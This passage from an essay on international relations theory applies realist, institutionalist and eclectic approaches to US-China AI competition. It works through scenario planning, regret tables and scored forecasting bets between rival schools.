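One of their examples is Robert Jervis's *American Foreign Policy in a New Era* (2005), which tries to explain why the strongest developed states no longer prepare for war with each other. Constructivists credit a norm against violence, liberals credit trade and democracy, and realists credit American dominance and nuclear weapons. Jervis thought none of these explanations was enough alone. In his account, leaders came to see conquest as difficult and unnecessary, nuclear weapons raised the cost of war, and the spread of democracy weakened nationalism. Some of these causes also grew stronger over time. For example, countries came to depend less on land for their wealth, and these states learned to treat each other as partners during their decades as Cold War allies.

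An analyst can also apply Jervis's explanation to the United States and China. War between them would be enormously destructive, but they lack the shared values and history as allies. Conquest may also seem to offer some gain, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. An analyst could reasonably conclude that this peace is less secure than the one between the United States and Germany, though Jervis's explanation doesn't provide a probability.

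Sil and Katzenstein cited Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. That finding is about how people think, so it doesn't show that an eclectic theory forecasts better than a realist one.

David Lake, in *Why "isms" Are Evil* (2011), supported eclecticism and attacked the schools much more harshly, comparing them to religious sects. He argued that scholars sort each other into schools, reward the members with the most extreme positions, study the cases that suit their own school, and then claim that it explains nearly everything. His most serious charge is that scholars mistake schools for theories, which he said makes a contest between schools a game of "heads I win, tails you lose". Waltz's assumptions, for example, are compatible with both balancing and bandwagoning.

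He wanted authors to state what their theories can't explain, and to describe every theory in terms of interests, interactions and institutions. A realist might say that two governments considering an AI treaty want relative power, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. An institutionalist might say that they share an interest in avoiding accidents, and that inspectors could help them act on it. Put this way, the two disagree about what the governments want and whether inspections would change their behaviour, and researchers can investigate both questions.

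Lake feared that eclectic researchers would not understand one another without some shared vocabulary. But Nau (2011), in *No Alternative to "Isms"*, objected that Lake's vocabulary favours some theories because it puts interests ahead of identities. A constructivist, for example, would want to know why Washington and Beijing see each other as rivals before listing what each wants.

### Loose lists and flexible mixtures

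In *Leaving Theory Behind*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2013) argued that the field was neglecting theory. They welcomed a variety of theories, including modest ones about particular problems, and weren't attacking eclecticism. They objected to studies that test whether two things go together without asking why. They quoted the political scientist Christopher Achen's complaint about "garbage-can lists of variables" and warned that even a list of well-tested findings doesn't explain how the findings fit together.

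Their argument still matters for eclectic work. Suppose American chip controls push China to make more of its own chips, and those chips speed up its AI progress. A statistician who compared only years with the same Chinese chip output would find no link between the controls and that progress, and might conclude that the controls had no effect. To avoid this mistake, the statistician needs a theory of what causes what.

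A reply on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, said the remedy for poor tests is better tests. It added that simple findings can lead to theories, as happened when researchers noticed that democracies rarely fight each other.

Mearsheimer and Walt also say that a weak theory is better than none, especially in new situations. They point out that strategists had to invent deterrence theory after 1945 because they had few precedents for nuclear weapons. But a weak theory can be worse than none if people trust it too much, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

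Eclectics face the opposite danger, since a mixture of theories can fit almost any outcome. Suppose a realist gives a 10% chance that the United States and China will agree to limit AI, and an institutionalist gives 60%. An analyst who trusts them equally should say 35%. But an analyst who doesn't state the weights beforehand could claim that any figure from 10% to 60% follows from the same mixture. Publishing the weights also lets the analyst update them after the outcome. An agreement would raise the weight on institutionalism from 50% to 86%, and the lack of one would lower it to 31%.

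Sil and Katzenstein offered no such rule for weighting theories. *Pragmatism, pluralism, and eclecticism* (2020) supports their aims but argues that they overstated some advantages of their approach, notably its ability to avoid hard philosophical questions about social science. An official can leave those questions unanswered, but still has to decide how much to trust each theory when the theories imply different policies.

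### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners try to prepare for several futures without deciding which is most likely. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drafted the scenarios in RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* from existing research, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them. They sorted the scenarios by how many actors lead the development of AGI and by who gains from it.

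| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US rivals gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both the US and its rivals lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter summary, describes a scenario called "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts AI development after a large-scale AI malfunction, and another called "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which war stops it.

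Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list what must be true for a plan or scenario to work, then choose signposts that would show an assumption failing. The coalition scenario, for example, assumes that the United States stays ahead in AI research, that American companies and agencies adopt AI quickly, that AI helps defenders keep pace with attackers, and that American and European regulators work together. A planner could count the chip rule of November 2026 as evidence for this scenario, since the coalition also denies its rivals chips. The planner could count Trump's opposition to global AI rules as evidence against the scenario, because it makes a joint approach with Europe less likely.

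The eight scenarios were chosen for their possible impact, so the share of them with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Two end with AGI development stopped, but that doesn't mean there is a 25% chance of it.

They also assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so they left out futures in which AI disappoints. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, includes one called "Plateau", in which models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026 and AI settles into narrow uses. That scenario is already out of date, since AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But armies and companies could still adopt AI slowly, and a government that planned only for RAND's eight futures would not be ready for that. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop held by Canada's Centre for International Governance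 Innovation, recommends preparing for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years.

Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers also developed, adds computer modeling to this kind of planning. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the cases where it fails have in common, then change the policy and run the model again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across most of the combinations, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

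A RAND model of rival AI blocs could serve as a starting point. It tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely it is used, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has. Under some assumptions the blocs move towards balance, and under others the gap grows until nobody can close it, which can happen because the leading AI systems speed up AI research or because wide use earns money for further investment. If subsidies for one giant data centre kept the United States ahead only under the assumption that AI speeds up its own development, analysts using the model would call the policy fragile.

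### Comparing policies by regret

An invented example shows how a government might choose a policy without knowing which theory is right. It can race to build the best AI, negotiate limits, or hedge by building AI and restricting chips while it keeps negotiating. The numbers measure how good each result would be for the government. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy would have done in the same situation.

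| Policy | Realism is right | Liberal institutionalism is right | AI spreads slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Negotiate | 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If institutionalism is right, a government that raced gets 2 when it could have had 9, so its regret is 7. A government that negotiated has the same regret if realism is right. Hedging is not the best policy under either theory, but its regret is at most 3.

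A government willing to estimate probabilities can compare averages instead. If we leave out slow AI and let *p* be the probability that realism is right, racing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, negotiating is worth *p* + 9(1 − *p*), and hedging is always worth 6. Racing is better than hedging if *p* is above 2/3, and negotiating is better than hedging if *p* is below 3/8, so hedging is best only for a government that thinks the probability is between about 38% and 67%. The evidence about the theories is weak enough that many careful people would probably choose a probability in that range, but a committed realist would not.

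This result depends on the hedge scoring 6 under both theories, and it could score lower if its parts undermine each other. Beijing might refuse to limit its AI while Washington is withholding chips. Washington also can't both trade the controls away for a deal and keep them in case the deal fails. Talks could also weaken the controls if officials delay new ones to protect a summit.

Suppose the hedge pays only 4 under each theory for these reasons. Racing and negotiating both pay 5 on average at *p* = 50%, and at any other probability one of them pays more than 5, so a government that chooses by average payoff would never hedge. A government that mainly wants to avoid a terrible mistake still would, because the hedge's largest regret, 5, remains the smallest of the three. If the controls ended the talks completely and the hedge paid 2 under institutionalism, its largest regret would rise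 to 7 and it would lose that advantage too.

The little evidence so far suggests that controls don't stop all talks, since Washington tightened them in the same week as the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions. But that agreement required little of either side, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a real cap under the same pressure. Controls might even help, as Salib argues, if the threat of them persuades Beijing to accept mutual limits. In that case the hedge could be worth more than 6.

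### Hedged strategies for AI

One recent proposal tries to reduce the danger of an AGI race without relying on a treaty. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous in itself, and that people pursue it because they expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on Cold War nuclear planning, in which riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate. Once each superpower had missiles hidden in submarines, neither had to fire first for fear of losing its whole arsenal. Frelinger and Mueller want to make America's AI industry and the systems it depends on similarly resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack and an attack would disrupt American progress less.

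Resilience has some value in every column of the example above. It protects against a hostile rival, makes holding back less frightening, and helps against ordinary hackers even if AI spreads slowly. But it would help little if the first state with AGI gained a lasting advantage, since a country could keep all its data centres running and still lose.

It also conflicts with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea of deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can damage each other's AI projects. A government that wanted both would have to protect its own data centres while keeping its rival's vulnerable, and the rival is unlikely to accept that. So the parts of a hedged strategy can undermine each other, and the strategy as a whole can conflict with a rival's.

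*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of mathematical games to study when the United States and China might cooperate. Adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could give both states a reason to hold back. A simpler example shows why the size of the danger matters. Suppose racing gains a state 3 points whatever its rival does, and each state that races adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which both states would lose 200 points. Racing adds only 2 points to a state's own expected loss, less than the 3 it gains, so both race. The chance of disaster is then 2%, and each state gains 3 points but expects to lose 4. If each racing state added 2% instead, racing would add 4 points to its own expected loss, and neither would race even without a treaty.

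Cooperation would then depend on what leaders believe about the danger, which can change much faster than the balance of power. But leaders who put the chance of disaster at 1% when it is really 2% would still race. Other strategists have avoided committing to one expectation of AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, studies how AGI could change competition with China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, including a global security system stable enough for rivals to coexist.

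Hedging also conflicts with the view that one danger matters far more than the others. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable. If the most dangerous period is when nobody knows who is close to AGI, slowing development prolongs it. This argument assumes that AGI would make the situation clearer, which is doubtful because outsiders would find a finished system's abilities about as hard to see as an unfinished one's.

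Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, fear almost the opposite. Their view adds another column to the table. Suppose that if they are right, racing and hedging would each lose 100 points, while negotiating a ban would lose 50 because the ban might fail. The largest regret from negotiating is then 7, compared with 50 for each of the other options. If the other three columns are equally likely, negotiating also has a better average than hedging once the chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right exceeds about 1.3%.

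But someone who fears permanent Chinese domination could add a column in which only racing avoids a loss of 100, and then racing would win. Regret alone can't settle whether to include that column, because it doesn't account for how likely each column is. Officials therefore need to forecast which disasters are likely enough to include before they can use a table like this one.

### Bets between schools

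Philip Tetlock has proposed that rival schools agree on questions, bet on the answers and keep score. Both sides have to accept the wording before anyone knows the outcome, which makes it much harder to explain a failure away. A school can still say that the person who bet was a poor representative, so it should choose several people and average their forecasts.

When a realist and an institutionalist disagree about how likely an event is, both can expect to gain from a bet on it. Suppose the realist gives it a 15% chance and the institutionalist gives it 45%. If the institutionalist buys a contract from the realist for $30 that pays $100 if the event happens, each expects to gain $15 on average. Over many such questions, their Brier scores show whose forecasts were more accurate, and by how much.

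These three questions would suit a first round. The schools should disagree on each, and the second tests whether chip controls undermine talks.

| Question | What counts as yes | What does not count | Who should give the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US and China sign a checkable limit on AI training by 31 December 2028? | Both governments publish a signed text that caps computing power, chips or electricity for AI training and lets the other side or a third party check | Joint statements, promises to consult, or a cap without checks; neither legislature has to approve the text | Institutionalists |
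| If the US adds a new restriction on China's access to AI chips during 2027, will the two governments hold a formal meeting on AI within 180 days? | The US government publishes the restriction in its official register, and both governments confirm a meeting with AI on its agenda | Phone calls, or meetings between companies or scholars; if there is no new restriction, the bet is off | Institutionalists, who expect regular talks to survive a dispute |
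| Will the US or China accuse the other's government of disabling a data centre used for AI by 31 December 2029? | A head of government, foreign ministry or national intelligence agency makes the accusation publicly and on the record | Accusations of spying or theft, or leaks from unnamed officials; the accusation need not be true | Realists |

The schools would also need a judge to settle disputes, such as a panel with one member from each school and a third whom both accept. The question about data centres measures accusations of sabotage because both sides might refuse to admit to it, so a "no" wouldn't prove that none had happened.

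Scholars have had little reason to take part. If Lake is right that the profession rewards bold and extreme positions, a famous theorist has more to lose than to gain from a public score. Governments and foundations could change this by asking for a scored record before they pay for advice.

Three questions would be too few to tell the schools apart, especially since relations between Washington and Beijing affect all of them. Suppose one school always forecasts 15%, the other always forecasts 45%, and one of these figures is the true chance. A common test for ruling out luck is whether the difference in their Brier scores is at least twice its standard error. Reaching that threshold would take about 23 independent questions if the true chance is 15% and about 44 if it is 45%, or roughly two to four years at ten questions a year. If the schools forecast 25% and 35% instead, it would take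 about 300 questions if the lower figure is right and about 364 if the higher one is, or roughly 30 to 36 years.
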